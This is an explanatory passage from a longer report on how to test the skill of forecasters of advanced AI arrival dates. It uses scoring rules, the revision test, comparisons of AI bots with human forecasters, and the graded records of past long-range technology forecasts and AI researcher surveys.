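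Answers to questions about AI are probably much more correlated than that, since most depend on how fast the whole field moves. According to the 2026 Astral Codex Ten blog post *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, but some experts doubt that this shows a problem with the forecasters' methods. AI capabilities rise together, so the misses from 2022 to 2026 may be one big correlated failure. If so, someone who expected fast progress and got thirty AI questions right may likewise have made only one good call. Questions spread over many technologies and several decades would provide better evidence.

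Another problem is that when many forecasters are tested, some will pass by luck. *ForecastBench*, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, had tested 527 forecasters by 11 August 2026, according to *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026). On some of its questions, entrants see the current price from a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. If every entrant were exactly as accurate as that price, about 26 of the 527 would still pass a one-sided test, at the 5% level, for being more accurate. After allowing for the number of tests, Dominus found that no entrant was more accurate than the price and 442 were less accurate.

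### Tests that need no arrival

Researchers can test forecasters before advanced AI arrives by asking them about milestones on the way, such as benchmark scores, the computing power used in training or the revenue of AI companies. The forecasters should commit to their probabilities in advance, and the baseline they are compared with should include the existing trend. Good results would show skill at forecasting AI progress, but they would be weaker evidence of skill at predicting the arrival date, which also depends on the disputed threshold for advanced AI.

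Skill on milestones also has to carry over to longer horizons. The simplest test is to give the same people similar questions about three months, one year, three years and ten years ahead, and see how quickly their advantage over the baseline shrinks. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues that made a similar comparison. Superforecasters, people picked for their accuracy in earlier tournaments, could distinguish events that would happen from those that would not 300 days ahead as well as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. So some people can forecast about five times as far ahead as others, at least within a year.

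Another test is whether people give consistent answers when the same question is worded differently. A person's probabilities that advanced AI will and will not arrive by 2040 should add up to 100%, and a person who names 2040 as the median date should give a 50% chance of arrival by then. If a group gives 20% under one wording and 60% under an equivalent one, at least one answer is wrong by 20 percentage points or more. Whatever the true probability, the inconsistency adds at least 0.2² = 0.04 to the expected Brier score, averaged over the two answers, which is twice the gain that took 440 questions to detect.

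AI forecasters can fail in a similar way. Staff at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that when an AI forecaster is instructed to assume fast AI progress, it raises its estimates on all questions about AI without really working out what that would imply for each one.

Consistency is necessary for accuracy but doesn't prove skill. Even the elapsed-time prior is perfectly consistent. Agreement between forecasters proves little too. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, reports that two AI systems put the probability of the US rate of colds halving by 2040 at 7% and 8.8%, while a human superforecaster put it at 5–10%. They may all be right, but they may also agree only because they relied on the same history of failed vaccines.

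### What revisions reveal

The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin devised a test that works before the outcome is known. It uses only the forecaster's revisions to their predictions.

A rational forecaster's expected next probability equals the current one. If she expected news to raise her 50% to 60%, she should say 60% already. Her uncertainty about a yes-or-no event can be measured as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. When she moves from p to q:

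fall in uncertainty = p(1 − p) − q(1 − q) = (q − p)² + (2p − 1)(q − p)

The last term averages to zero, because q equals p on average. So her squared revisions must equal, on average, the fall in her uncertainty. For example, if she is at 50% and the next piece of news will move her to 70% or 30% with equal chance, her squared revision will be 0.2² = 0.04 either way. Her uncertainty will fall by the same amount, from 0.25 to 0.21.

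Here are three invented forecasters, who each gave five probabilities, a year apart, that a certain milestone would come by 2035:

| Forecaster | Probabilities | Sum of squared revisions | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 50%, 60%, 40%, 70%, 90% | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Emil | 50%, 80%, 30%, 70%, 90% | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| Frida | 50%, 52%, 54%, 56%, 58% | 0.0016 | 0.0064 |

Dora's squared revisions add up to 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.18, close to the 0.16 fall in her uncertainty, from 0.25 to 0.09. Emil moved three times as much as his final confidence can justify, so he probably overreacted to news. Frida moved too little, and her small steps all went the same way, so anyone could have guessed her fourth forecast after seeing the third.

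A single sequence of forecasts can't show that a forecaster is irrational, because the equality between revisions and the fall in uncertainty holds only on average, and a rational forecaster sometimes gets contradictory news. The test therefore needs many questions, but a single surprise about AI can move the forecasts on all of them at once. Passing the test doesn't prove skill either. Someone who says 30% every year passes until the question resolves, because they make no revisions and their uncertainty doesn't fall.

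The test applies to probabilities for a fixed date, but many published records give only a median. *If Anyone Builds It* reports that the Metaculus community's median date for the first "truly general AI" was 2049 in 2021, 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023. Two moves in the same direction are suggestive, but if each move was equally likely to go either way, both would be towards an earlier date one time in four. The passing of time alone can't explain the moves, because a forecaster who used the elapsed-time prior would have made the median two years later with each year that passed.

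### Whether better forecasters keep lowering the error

Another test of the sceptical argument is whether new forecasters keep reducing the error on comparable questions. Improvement should stop if forecasters are already close to the limit of what anyone can know. If it continues, part of the earlier error was reducible.

In a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They base this on their view that irreducible error in forecasting is high and that human performance is "essentially near that limit".

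AI forecasters have since caught up with top humans on short questions, or nearly so. Metaculus has compared teams of its best bots with its professional forecasters in six tournaments. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores:

| Tournament | Bots' average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
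| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead over the bots was statistically significant in three of the four earlier tournaments, but not in either of the 2026 tournaments. The change since 2025 is too large to be luck, though the lack of a significant lead doesn't prove that the two teams are now equal. In summer 2026, four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring.

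On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to everyone, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth. One developer in Texas built the winner and told Hindustan Times that he had spent less than 150 hours on it. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, describes such results as "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions". He also thinks AI forecasters could still improve a lot, because some of their faults look easy to fix, such as sometimes being unable to read web pages that humans can.

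The evidence from ForecastBench is harder to interpret. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-values were 0.41 for Cassi's system and 0.14 to 0.16 for the others, which means only that the data couldn't rule out equal accuracy. The institute also hadn't collected superforecasters' predictions since 2024, so it estimated how they would have done on newer questions. It acknowledged that such estimates become less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

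Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, criticizes the comparison in a post titled *Not So Fast*. It points out that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and update often. It also suspects that AI systems copy the market prices they see, since an earlier analysis found a correlation of 0.994 between those prices and GPT-4.5's forecasts.

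A system that copies market prices beats chance because the prices are informative. But it adds no information to them, so it can't show that the limit is higher than people thought. An unreviewed preprint, *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), claims that the leading language models add close to nothing and that larger models do no better. Copying can't explain the Metaculus results as easily, because Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots.

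Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far. It implies that bots will match the best human forecasters and then stop improving, so bots that pull clearly ahead would refute it. Astral Codex Ten expects a decisive answer within two years, which seems right if the bots keep improving. If they level off, the result will be more ambiguous, because humans and bots read much the same news and could both be limited by the available information, as the Dutch models of births were.

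### From months to decades

These results come from short-term questions. Metaculus asked its spring questions from January 2026 and had the answers by May, and the Metaculus Cup lasts about four months. Good Judgment notes in its post *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the questions resolved so far on *ForecastBench* are mostly short-term and rich in data. A forecaster at the AI company Mantic told Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgment still has an edge over periods of years, but AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to test this properly.

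In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, Sempere (2023) gives two reasons why skill on short questions may not carry over to long ones. People can't learn from quick feedback when a question takes decades to resolve. They may also pick up habits that help with short questions but hurt with long ones, such as assuming that things will change more slowly than they expect. Metaculus builds this habit into its own bots by instructing them to lean towards the status quo, because change is usually slow.

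A small bias of this kind can barely affect a forecaster's score on short-term questions but make it much worse on long-term ones. Suppose a type of event has a 2% chance of happening each month, and a forecaster thinks the chance is 1%. On one-month questions, her expected Brier score is 0.0197, against 0.0196 for someone who knows the true chance. Detecting that difference with 80% power would take about 6,000 independent questions. Over ten years, the true chance that the event happens at least once is 91%, but she would say 70%. Her expected Brier score is then 0.125, against 0.081 for someone who knows the true chance.

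A quicker way to test long forecasts would be to train a model only on text from before 1995, ask it about 2015 and grade its answers the same day. Astral Codex Ten calls an experiment like this the dream setup, and AI forecasting companies already test their systems on past events by giving them snapshots of old data. The main danger is that later information leaks in through the training text or the search results. Even a perfect version would cover only a few separate periods of history, so the same unexpected events would affect many of its questions.

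### Results that would count

These results would be evidence of skill:

- Forecasters beat both the trend and several versions of the elapsed-time prior on hundreds of questions, set at least five years ahead and spread over many technologies and periods.
- Those who do best at one year also tend to do best at five and ten years.
- Forecasters' 80% intervals for past arrival dates contained about 80% of the dates and were clearly narrower than intervals taken from the historical record.
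- New forecasters, human or AI, keep lowering the error on comparable long questions, without copying a market price.

Passing the tests of wording and revisions would make such results more believable, but would not be enough without them.

These would be evidence against skill:

- The advantage over the baseline disappears within a few years, in a test large enough to have detected it.
- Equivalent wordings produce very different dates from the same people.
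- Over many questions, forecasters' revisions are much larger or smaller than the fall in their uncertainty, or outsiders can predict their direction.
- Forecasters who did well in one period do no better than the baseline in the next.

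## How long-range forecasts outside AI have fared

People have long published forecasts for distant years, and many of those years have now passed. Luke Muehlhauser of the funder Open Philanthropy searched this record for forecasts made at least ten years ahead. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) explains why he learned very little from it.

### Why old forecasts are hard to grade

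Many old forecasts are too vague to check. One from 1964 gave a range of 1972 to 1988 for "reliable weather forecasts" to come into use, but no standard of accuracy for calling them reliable. Another from the same year gave a range of 1971 to 1991 for a central data store with "wide access". The internet grew steadily from the late 1960s, so the decade in which this came true depends on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people.

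Even a precise forecast can be hard to check if nobody collected the right data. A 1967 forecast was that about 232 million Americans would be aged 14 or over in 2000. Researchers commissioned by Muehlhauser found two sources for the true figure, but the sources disagreed substantially, and one covered only people aged 15 and over.

Forecasters also rarely stated how confident they were, so nobody can check their calibration. Words like "possibly" and "likely" don't help much, because people use them for very different probabilities.

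It is usually too late to establish a baseline for how hard a set of old forecasts was. Anyone can build up a good record with easy predictions, such as that the world will have more than 5 billion people in ten years. Muehlhauser would compare the forecasts with a poll of educated people from the same time, or with a simple extrapolation of the trend. But few forecasters ran such a poll, and a poll run now can't measure what people expected in 1967.

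Most forecasters had little incentive to be accurate, because they had no plan to check the results. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, the people and funders behind even the most prominent exercises never checked them. Few exercises had several people or methods compete on the same questions. When one method did better, the difference could be due to the people who used it, because researchers hadn't assigned forecasters to methods at random.

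Muehlhauser's last doubt was whether the results would apply to his own work. The best studies used precise questions with fixed answers, often about things that had happened many times before. A funder's questions are often hasty and imprecise, and some concern events that have never happened. Forecasts of advanced AI also concern an event that has never happened.

Most of the record of long-range forecasts can't be judged for accuracy, so it doesn't show that such forecasts are bad. This weakens arguments from famous failures as much as arguments from famous successes.

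Muehlhauser's colleagues kept making numerical forecasts about their grants so that they could grade the forecasts later. In *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?*, Prieto (2022) reported an average Brier score of 0.217, compared with 0.250 for always stating the base rate, which gives a skill score of 0.13. But staff usually graded their own forecasts, and too little time had passed to grade many ten-year forecasts.

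### A hundred technologies for the year 2000

The best-known attempt to grade old technology forecasts is *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002). It examines *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book in which the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Eight experts from industry and universities rated each innovation on a five-point scale, from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?"

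*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that about 45% of the forecasts proved accurate. Experts gave some of their best ratings to the forecasts of widespread business use of computers and of satellite broadcasts received directly at home. They gave some of their worst to the forecasts of human hibernation and of mining with nuclear explosives.

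Unusually, Kahn and Wiener gave some indication of their confidence. They wrote that a responsible person could argue that each innovation was very likely, and that they themselves would probably agree in 90–95% of cases. Muehlhauser takes this to mean they expected 90 to 95 of the hundred innovations to arrive. He supports this reading with the book's second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, which it gives odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or 17% to 83%. The innovations on the main list should therefore have had a probability above 83%.

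If they gave each of the hundred 90%, and 45 arrived, their average Brier score is:

0.45 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.55 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.45

Even at 83%, Kahn and Wiener would have scored 0.39, which on this reading is much worse than the 0.25 someone would have scored by answering 50% every time. They might have objected to being scored this way, though, because they said in their book that they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future.

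Albright sorted the forecasts by field into nine groups. About 80% of those on computers and communication were correct, against 50% or less in each of the other groups. He suggests that computing forecasts did better because people could already see sustained trends of rising capability and falling cost in 1967. This fits the evidence that extrapolating technology costs works tolerably well.

But computing may simply have advanced so quickly that almost any hopeful forecast about it came true. Every item on the list was a prediction that something would arrive, so a reader who believed them all would have been right as often as Kahn and Wiener, in computing and in every other field.

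### Military technology in 2020

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found a similar gap. They collected 81 statements about the military technology of 2020 from works published between 1991 and 2000, including an adventure novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists graded the statements they felt qualified to judge, from 0 ("not true at all") to 1 ("entirely true"). A technology counted as available if any country had tested a complete system, offered it for sale or put it into use, even experimentally.

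The forecasts' average grade was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, communication, command and cyber warfare averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. Sensing scored highest, at 0.95, and weapons for targets in direct view scored lowest, at 0.50.

Kott and Perconti conclude that long-term forecasts of technology "can be quite accurate", but their method leaves plenty of room for doubt. They dropped statements that were too vague and turned cautious ones ("possible, if research succeeds") into plain assertions. When the judges disagreed, they chose the prevailing view, giving extra weight to the judges they considered most knowledgeable. The judges and both researchers worked for the US Army. The study also had no baseline to compare the forecasts' accuracy with. Nor did it count important technologies that arrived without anyone on their list having forecast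 them, which Kott and Perconti acknowledge and which may be a deeper problem.

Kott and Perconti contrast their result with a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, in which only 14% of technology forecasts made 11 or more years ahead succeeded, compared with 38–39% of shorter ones. Much of the difference between the two studies probably comes from how they graded forecasts. Fye and colleagues used forecasts that named a year, and counted a success only if the event came within 30% of the forecast's horizon. A forecast made in 1995 for 2020 would have had to come true between about mid-2012 and mid-2027. If the technology arrived in 2003, the forecast would fail under that rule but succeed under Kott and Perconti's, which only required the technology to exist by 2020.

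The 14% is more relevant than the 76% to whether arrival dates are predictable, because a person can be right that a technology will exist in 25 years and still be bad at predicting when it will appear.

### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

In 2022, Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky commissioned the research firm Arb to grade the non-fiction predictions of three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. As he explains in *The track record of futurists seems fine*, he wanted people who had thought hard about developments somewhat like AI, and whom he hadn't picked because they were famous for being right. (Clarke is a questionable choice on the last count, since part of his fame comes from having proposed communication satellites in 1945.)

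Arb had about eight weeks for the work. According to Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, Arb's researchers searched old books and essays for predictions and worked with contractors to score hundreds of them. A prediction earned 2 points if clearly right, 1 if ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 if clearly wrong. Arb also offered readers five dollars for each spreadsheet cell they got it to correct.

Some of the successes are impressive. In 1964, Asimov predicted that people would use their phone screens to see the person they were calling, study documents and photographs, and read passages from books. Arb's overall verdict was more modest. In *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, Leech (2022) says that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either" and that "maybe doing futurism works fine".

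Karnofsky judged the futurists' record favourably. He examined it because forecasts about superintelligent AI would deserve more weight if thoughtful people could foresee technology fifty years ahead. He thought other research on futurists broadly agreed with him, though he called it "mostly ambiguous".

Critics question whether such grades mean much. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer defends them as informative but acknowledges the dispute, citing the writer Dan Luu, who published his own analysis of futurists' predictions and responded to several similar analyses. Spicer's experiment shows how much the grades depend on the grader. He had a language model extract and grade the predictions in one of Asimov's newspaper articles. Of the ten predictions he could match with Arb's, seven received the same score. But the model had generally graded more harshly than Arb, and he had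 adjusted its instructions a few times to bring its scores closer.

Lenient grading is especially unreliable when a prediction is vague, because the grader knows what happened and can choose whichever reading fits. Even if critics and defenders agreed on every grade, they would still disagree about whether "fine" was the right word, because Arb's scores don't show how well anyone else would have done.

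### What a hit rate leaves out

A hit rate is the share of someone's predictions that came true, and it can be the same whether they chose well or at random. Suppose military writers in the 1990s considered 200 possible technologies and predicted that 100 of them would exist by 2020. If 76 of those did, their hit rate was 76%. If 76 of the 100 they left out also arrived, they did no better than they would have by choosing at random. If only 20 of the others arrived, they chose very well.

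The missing information is what happened to the technologies they rejected. Without it, nobody can measure discrimination.

A low hit rate is just as hard to interpret. Fye and colleagues counted a 20-year forecast as correct if the true arrival date fell between year 14 and year 26, a 12-year window. If true arrival dates were spread evenly over the next hundred years, such a forecast would succeed by luck 12% of the time. If they were spread evenly over the next forty, it would succeed 30% of the time. So a hit rate of 14% could be slightly better than chance or much worse. Fye and colleagues compared their forecasts with a model of random guessing, but Muehlhauser found it unconvincing.

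Forecasts that something will not happen make a fairer test. Kott and Perconti describe a small study from 1981, in which researchers considered 18 scenarios for mental health care thirty years later and predicted that nine would occur and nine wouldn't. They were right about 13. Random guessing would get at least 13 right about 5% of the time, so this is weak evidence of skill. A simple rule such as "nothing much will change" might have done equally well.

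### Experts against simple rules

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), a long-running study of specialists' forecasts about politics and economics. He asked them precise questions with answers that covered every outcome, such as whether a country's growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same over the next five years. Random guesses among three answers would be right a third of the time, so the specialists' accuracy could be compared with chance.

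The experts did better than chimpanzees throwing darts, although people often cite the study as showing otherwise. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) restates the study's finding that specialists struggled to beat experts from other fields. The specialists also struggled to beat a rule that projected past frequencies forward, at least for changes of leader, policy and economic indicators.

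Most of those forecasts looked one to five years ahead. Accuracy fell as the horizon grew longer, though Muehlhauser found the decline smaller than he had expected from the way people talk about it. Tetlock once wrote that there was no evidence of anyone predicting geopolitics or economics ten years out "beyond the excruciatingly obvious". He had asked a few questions with longer horizons, but their outcomes weren't known yet.

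### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

Tetlock and colleagues graded forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about two things that change slowly. In both years, forecasters gave probabilities that particular countries would openly become nuclear powers, with at least one verified test, within the next 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also gave probabilities that particular borders would change, including through secession, over the same periods. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022.

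The groups were small. Thirteen people took part in 1988, four of them specialists in nuclear proliferation. In 1997 there were 34, including 11 specialists in proliferation and 9 in borders or secession. The rest were well-educated generalists.

Tetlock and colleagues used two baselines. "No change" gives every event a probability of zero. The base-rate rule gives every country or border the same probability, equal to the share that did in fact change. Nobody could have known that share in advance, which gives the rule an unfair advantage. These are the average Brier scores, where lower is better:

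| Subject and horizon | No change | Base rate | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

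The specialists clearly beat the generalists and the baselines on nuclear weapons in forecasts 10 and 25 years out. At 25 years, their skill score against the base rate was about 0.5, compared with about 0.2 for the generalists. Specialist knowledge made no difference on borders. Both groups beat the baselines there, but their skill against the base rate fell from about a third at 5 and 10 years to about an eighth at 25.

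The specialists gave high probabilities to the countries that got the bomb and low ones to most of those that didn't. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023), a reply to commentators, gives the average 25-year forecasts. Specialists gave India, Pakistan and North Korea, the three countries that did become declared nuclear powers, between 71% and 75%, while generalists gave them between 51% and 54%. Specialists gave Taiwan, Egypt, Japan, South Korea and Saudi Arabia between 1% and 6%, in each case less than generalists did. The specialists' one large miss was Iran, which they gave 52%.

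This is the best evidence that anyone can forecast world politics 25 years ahead, but it depends on very few events. Only five of the 42 nuclear questions with a 25-year horizon had positive outcomes, and those five cover just three countries, because the researchers asked about Pakistan and North Korea in both years. Pakistan also tested its weapons in response to India's tests the same year. The significance tests treat each combination of country and horizon as a separate case, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

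The base-rate rule is also a weak benchmark because it gives Sweden the same probability as Pakistan. Tetlock and colleagues name five candidate countries with active weapons programmes: North Korea, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and Libya. Suppose a rule gave 50% to these five and to India, which had exploded a nuclear device in 1974, and 0% to every other country. It would give 50% on 11 of the 42 questions, including all five with positive outcomes, and score 11 × 0.25/42, or about 0.07. This is better than the generalists and somewhat worse than the specialists, though this rule benefits from hindsight too, since it was chosen with the outcomes known. The specialists' advantage over a sensible rule of thumb may therefore be much smaller than their advantage over the base rate.

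To check whether the result depended on how history happened to turn out, the researchers rescored the forecasts as if Iran, Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had all acquired nuclear weapons. Everyone's scores got much worse, and the specialists' lead shrank but didn't disappear.

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the study's other weaknesses. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in multiples of 10%. This forced them to round small risks to zero or up to 10%, and 65% of all answers were zero. The researchers also deliberately chose slow-changing subjects to give long-range forecasters some chance of success. The result shows that long-range forecasting skill can exist, but not how common it is.

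### How risk adds up

In the same forecasts, people often raised their estimates too little for longer periods. A person who gives an event a 20% chance in the next five years, and expects the risk to stay the same, should give it 36% over ten years and 67% over twenty-five. Most people who started at 10% or more made this mistake, apparently because they stayed close to their first number.

The proliferation specialists were the most accurate and also came closest to adding up the risk correctly. The sample is too small to prove that better arithmetic improved their forecasts. A forecaster can also have good reasons to raise her estimates less, for example if she expects the danger to pass.

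The average of several people's probabilities beat both the base rate and the typical individual, and the improvement was largest at the longest horizon, 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that much of the disagreement at that horizon is random error, which averaging cancels out.

### Which long-range questions have shown skill

The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggests that long-range forecasts work when the same causes reliably produce the same effects. A country needs certain materials, skills and motives to build a nuclear weapon, and specialists know what to look for. Borders change for many reasons, most of them local, so border changes are harder to forecast. Specialist knowledge helps most when the causes are regular enough to learn but not so obvious that everyone knows them.

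Forecasts more than ten years ahead have beaten a baseline most convincingly on yes-or-no questions about slow change in a known set of candidates. Nuclear proliferation is the best case, and border changes are a weaker one. In two studies, forecasts of information technology came true more often than forecasts of other technologies, but without a baseline this may only mean that optimism about computers turned out to be right. The record is much worse for long-range forecasts of the year a particular technology would appear, which are the closest match to forecasting when advanced AI will arrive. Without a convincing baseline, Fye and colleagues' 14% doesn't show whether such forecasts beat chance.

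## How forecasts about AI have fared

In 1950, Alan Turing estimated that by 2000 a machine would pass his conversation test about 30% of the time. People have been predicting when human-level AI will arrive ever since. Nobody can yet grade the predictions for future dates, but researchers have compared the predicted dates with one another, and in the last few years they have begun to grade short-range forecasts of AI progress.

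### Ninety-five dated predictions

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI) searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, reduced each of the 95 to a single year. Armstrong took the midpoint if a prediction gave a range, and the 50% year if it gave one. He used the date unchanged if the prediction was for a slightly weaker or stronger form of AI.

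These rules can produce errors. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a page from a group that studies AI forecasts, points out that people who expect AI "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" probably mean much the same thing. But the midpoint rule can place their predictions 50 years apart.

The predictions often differed by fifty years. Two predictions that far apart must miss the true date by at least 25 years on average, whatever that date turns out to be.

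Armstrong and Sotala also tested two popular theories about AI forecasters. One is that forecasters always place AI about twenty years away, which is near enough to make their work look important but too far off for anyone to hold them to it. The data gave this some support, since 21 of 62 predictions by experts and 13 of 33 by non-experts were for 16 to 25 years ahead. The other is that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from dying of old age. The researchers could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these fell within five years of the expected death.

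Their gloomiest conclusion was that experts' predictions looked like those of non-experts, and that both looked like the 15 predictions that had already failed. This fits psychologists' finding that people get good at tasks that repeat and give quick feedback, since most AI experts get no feedback on the dates they predict.

Both comparisons have since run into trouble. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published dataset had no column for experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column on how people reached their predictions, in which "expert authority" meant roughly that a prediction relied on expert intuition and gave no further argument. Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and three others therefore appeared as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agree that the finding was a mistake, and Armstrong redid the analysis with the forecasters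 sorted by field:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

Researchers working on general AI have predicted earlier dates than other forecasters, but the sample is small. AI Impacts counted 41 predictions since 2000, 13 of them by these researchers. People who expect AI soon are also more likely to go into the field, so the researchers' optimism may have come before their expertise, and the difference doesn't show that they know more.

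AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains that the comparison with failed predictions is misleading because predictions with short timelines are more likely to have failed already. Suppose that in each of the years 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010, four people predicted AI in 10, 20, 30 and 40 years respectively. By 2012, six of the sixteen predictions had failed: three of the 10-year ones, two of the 20-year ones and one 30-year one. The average timeline was about 17 years for the failed predictions and 25 for all sixteen. So if failed predictions look just like the whole set, recent predictions must differ from older ones, the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala inferred.

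Predictions made before 2000 put advanced AI roughly as many years away as those made after, although most of the predictions date from the same two decades. The six made before 1980 all gave it less time than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time.

AI Impacts notes that a forecast that always stays twenty years away can be reasonable, though it sounds absurd. It would be reasonable for a breakthrough that has the same chance of happening every year. Someone who always gives advanced AI an even chance of arriving within twenty years should see a one in two chance that it won't arrive in the next twenty years, and a one in eight chance that it won't arrive in the next sixty. Sixty years without advanced AI would therefore be only weak evidence against this forecaster.

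AI Impacts later cut the dataset from 95 predictions to 65, mainly by removing duplicates, survey results and entries that seemed to come from a biased search. It also found that people who volunteer a date in public tend to give earlier ones than similar people who answer surveys. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* puts the effect of such biases at less than a decade. Of the 2012 analysis's findings, only the wide disagreement still holds. That disagreement is a good reason for wide intervals, but it doesn't show that experts know nothing. AI Impacts guesses that AI predictions are less reliable than many other kinds but still "fairly informative".

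### Fifty years of surveys

People with exciting dates to announce have less influence on the result of a survey, because those running it choose whom to ask. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) collected several early surveys and added a new one. Since 2016, AI Impacts has run four larger surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues.

| Asked in | Respondents | Milestone | Median answer |
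|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 67 computer scientists | Intelligence at adult human level | 50 years, so about 2022 |
| 2006 | 123 people at a Dartmouth conference | Simulating every aspect of human intelligence | More than 50 years, so after 2056 |
| 2012–13 | 170 researchers and conference-goers | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| 2016 | AI researchers | Every task, better and more cheaply than humans | 2061 |
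| 2022 | About 700 AI researchers | The same | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | The same | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 AI researchers | The same | 2042 |

In 2006, two fifths of respondents at Dartmouth said that machines would never simulate all of human intelligence. Their answers don't fit the idea that people always predict AI will arrive in twenty years.

The 1972 median is the only one whose date has passed, and it was too early. Müller and Bostrom's respondents also gave a 10% chance by 2022, but the absence of advanced AI in 2022 is weak evidence about their accuracy. It favours someone who said 1% over someone who said 10% by a factor of only 0.99/0.90, or 1.1.

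The latest survey dates from December 2024, but AI Impacts published it only in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, the researchers sent 19,874 invitations and about 10% replied. The researchers think the sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues used to find participants.

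Advanced AI has not arrived, so the surveys cannot yet be scored for accuracy and are most useful as a test of whether forecasts are consistent. AI Impacts asks about two milestones. High-level machine intelligence means that unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour means that for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people. Machines that can do every task can surely do every occupation, so full automation of labour should come no later than high-level machine intelligence.

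In 2023, the respondents' median date for when machines could do every task was 2047, and for every occupation it was 2116, a gap of 69 years. In 2024 the medians were 2042 and 2098. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, suggest that full automation also requires companies to put the machines to work. Many respondents may have read the question that way, but the definition requires only that the machines could be built. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large.

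The inconsistency is large enough to matter for accuracy. In 2023, respondents gave full automation a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. A straight line between those points gives about a 15% chance by 2047, but respondents gave the other milestone a 50% chance by that year. Under the consistency test described earlier, a gap of 35 percentage points adds at least 0.03 to the expected Brier score. Different participants answered the two questions, so each person may have been consistent, but large groups from the same population shouldn't differ this much.

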